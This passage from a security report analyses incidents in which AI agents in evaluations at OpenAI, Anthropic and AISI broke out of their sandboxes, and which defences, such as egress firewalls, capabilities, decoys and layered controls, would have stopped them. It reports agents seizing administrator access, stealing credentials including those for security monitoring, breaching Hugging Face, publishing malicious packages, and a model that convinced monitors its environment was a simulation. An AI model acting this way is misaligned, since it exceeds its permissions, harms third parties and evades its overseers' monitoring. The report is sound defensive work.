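| Segmentation with egress limits | Prevented | Prevented only if it also blocked uploads | Prevented |
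| Capabilities | Delayed | Prevented | Prevented |
| Moving addresses and rebuilding hosts | Delayed by about two days | No effect | No effect |

Limiting outbound traffic would have helped most. At OpenAI, a firewall outside the package server could have let it contact only a few package registries, which would have closed the route to Hugging Face. The firewall would have to be beyond the agents' control, because rules they could edit would only have delayed them. On 19 July, agents that had gained administrator access changed OpenAI's cloud network in a way that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

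A list of permitted sites would not have been enough for AISI, because the attempt to insert malicious code took place on GitHub, which any list of sites for downloading tools would probably include. Package registries have the same problem. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An agent that only needs to download should have no way to upload, even to a permitted site.

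Capabilities can make that distinction. A right to download particular tools would have been enough for AISI's agents, and would not have let them contact a maintainer. In Anthropic's tests, each agent could have received a capability for only the fictional target. Agents in a capability system start with no access, so a misunderstanding between two companies is more likely to stop a test from running than to let it run on the open internet.

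At OpenAI, read-only tokens for the package server would have stopped agents from leaving their first notes there. They would not have fixed the server's flaws, one of which let agents turn an ordinary credential into administrator access. At Hugging Face, better tokens could have made the 14 exposed logins useless, for instance by requiring callers to prove they held a private key. But Hugging Face is open to the public, so the agents might have created their own accounts.

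Hiding the package server would not have helped, because the agents had permission to use it. Hiding OpenAI's other internal services could have slowed the agents when they explored the network. The organisations that Anthropic's models attacked had more to gain from hiding their services, since the models were outsiders there and had no keys. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found an application it could break into. If that application was not meant for the public, network hiding could have kept the model from reaching it.

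Changing the package server's address would not have stopped the agents at OpenAI, because they could keep looking it up by name. Rebuilding the server delayed them by less than two days. OpenAI notes that the model behind most of the activity had been in training while agents were already using the earlier notes and internet access. If the model learned these habits in training, rebuilding a server would not remove them. Replacing credentials is more useful, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen ones when OpenAI contacted it.

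### OpenAI's new network design

OpenAI's redesign assumes that an agent may take over its sandbox, a supporting service or even a whole cluster. The main changes are:

- Research clusters may contact only approved destinations, and the limits also cover indirect routes through shared services, cloud systems and private network links. High-risk workloads get no internet access of their own. Where a workflow needs web content, they can use a cached service.
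- Two separate layers isolate the network around high-risk workloads. One works at the sandbox and the other at the cluster.
- Gateways and independent firewalls enforce the boundaries, with further controls to keep workloads from changing them or opening new outbound paths.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any service that the workloads can still use, so that it can't become an easier way out.
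- OpenAI is adding tripwires, including decoys, to its monitoring.
- OpenAI's own models regularly attack the environment to test whether the controls still work.

High-risk code also has to run in virtual machines, which isolate it from the host more strongly than the earlier containers did. OpenAI wants to ensure that taking over one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. That is the right standard for this incident, because the package server alone provided a route to the internet.

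The design is hard to judge so far because OpenAI described several parts as still in development in August, including the more autonomous testing, and published no results from attacks on the finished system. The testing models also need containment, since an agent that looks for holes in a network could exploit one it finds.

OpenAI has also changed how staff respond to alerts. Fortune (2026) reported that the new monitoring notifies safety and security teams within 30 minutes and triggers an automatic pause if they can't resolve the alert in that time. OpenAI, however, says it expects staff to pause the activity themselves unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and that it is still building automatic shutdown for alerts that nobody answers.

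Either version would be a large improvement on the response in June, when staff investigated the agents' activity and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### How much a second layer adds

Suppose that each of two network layers fails to stop an agent 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

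$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025 = 0.25\%$$

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of an event that disables both layers at once, such as the theft of an administrator account that controls them both. The chance that both fail becomes

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.0224$$

or about 2.2%, nine times as high. Adding a third layer that is exposed to the same event would lower it only to 2.0%. Halving the chance of the event would lower it to 1.2%. A company with two reasonable layers may therefore gain more from finding out what they have in common than from buying another.

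The incidents include several common causes of this kind. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from a single store, including master keys for the package server and credentials for the security monitoring tool. The theft could therefore have helped an agent both control the server and interfere with the monitoring meant to detect this. OpenAI reported no such interference. All four Anthropic incidents came from environments built by one partner, and running more tests in them would have repeated the same mistake.

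A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the agent it watches. Anthropic tested new monitors that review an agent's reasoning after a run, but they missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's argument that its environment was a simulation. A monitor that examines network traffic doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. AISI discovered its incident through this kind of monitoring.

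The number of agents matters too. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 0.25% chance of getting through both layers, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0025)^{1200} \approx 95\%$$

If the agents can share information, one success may be enough for all of them. Their failures would not be fully independent in practice, but a thousand agents can still get through a layer that looks strong against one.

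### A coding agent's request in a combined design

A company could combine these measures for the coding agent that fixes its billing software. The agent would run in a virtual machine with its own identity, and the company would rebuild the machine after each task. If the agent needed a newer version of a library to fix a rounding error, its work might go as follows:

1. An ordinary program assigns the bug and issues narrow, short-lived tokens. They let the agent read the bug report, read the billing code and propose a change to it, and download packages. A gateway outside the virtual machine holds the tokens and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent can't copy them.
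2. The agent requests the library from the package server. The hypervisor allows the connection because the server is one of three permitted destinations. It would block a connection to the forgotten test server.
3. The policy engine checks the agent's identity, the token and the agent's recent behaviour, then allows the download. The agent can't write to the package server, so it can't leave notes there.
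4. The package server has copies of approved libraries and no internet access. If the new version is missing, the agent can request it only by name and version number. A separate program downloads it from an approved registry after a security check.
5. A firewall at the edge of the segment blocks all other outgoing traffic. It uses different software from the hypervisor, and different administrators control it.
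6. The agent submits its fix. Automated tests run on one of five machines reserved for this purpose, the same limit that reduced its potential reach to eight hosts in the 200-host example. A person then reviews the change.

The company also hides the real payroll database and gives the agent no key to it. Staff replace the database's name and password in the old configuration file with those of a decoy. If the agent looks up the decoy's name, the system suspends the agent and alerts a person.

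If the package server had an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's did, an agent that took it over would still have to defeat the outer firewall or trick the download program to reach the internet. But it could tamper with packages that other systems use. OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted item on its package server, although OpenAI found no evidence that another workload ran the replacement. The company could give agents a package server of their own and have every machine verify packages before installing them.

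Some paths have to stay open. The agent still has to read bug reports, and several coding agents could leave messages for one another in the code repository.

Address shuffling adds almost no protection to this design, because the firewalls block access to the other hosts even when their addresses change. The company would do better to spend that effort on rebuilding machines and replacing credentials.

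### What the combined design costs

Automatic checks add little delay. If each takes 10 milliseconds, checking 1,000 requests adds 10 seconds to the agent's work. Human approval takes much longer. If someone takes two hours to approve a missing library, the agent waits 720 times as long as it did for all those checks. The company can reduce the wait by stocking common libraries in advance, but staff then have to keep the copies up to date and remove versions with known flaws.

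Independent layers also create more work because staff have to make some changes twice. For example, when the billing system moves to a new server, the hypervisor's rules and the outer firewall's rules may both need updating. If one team forgets, the agent stops working even though its request is valid. Using one program to update both layers would avoid this, but a fault in that program could then make both layers fail.

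The company also needs someone who can investigate and restart the agent after a decoy triggers its suspension, including at night if the agent works then. For example, an agent told to clean up old configuration files might trigger a suspension by looking up the decoy payroll database to check whether anything still uses it.

The AI companies have given up much more. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic paused cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features. That effort began in April, before Anthropic discovered the incidents.

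Both companies still have to allow some exceptions. OpenAI lets certain research workloads fetch live web pages case by case, and Anthropic expects that some evaluations will need internet access. A company with a coding agent will face similar requests, for example when a bug appears only when the billing software contacts a bank's live service. The company could allow that one connection during the test and have the firewall remove the permission automatically afterwards.
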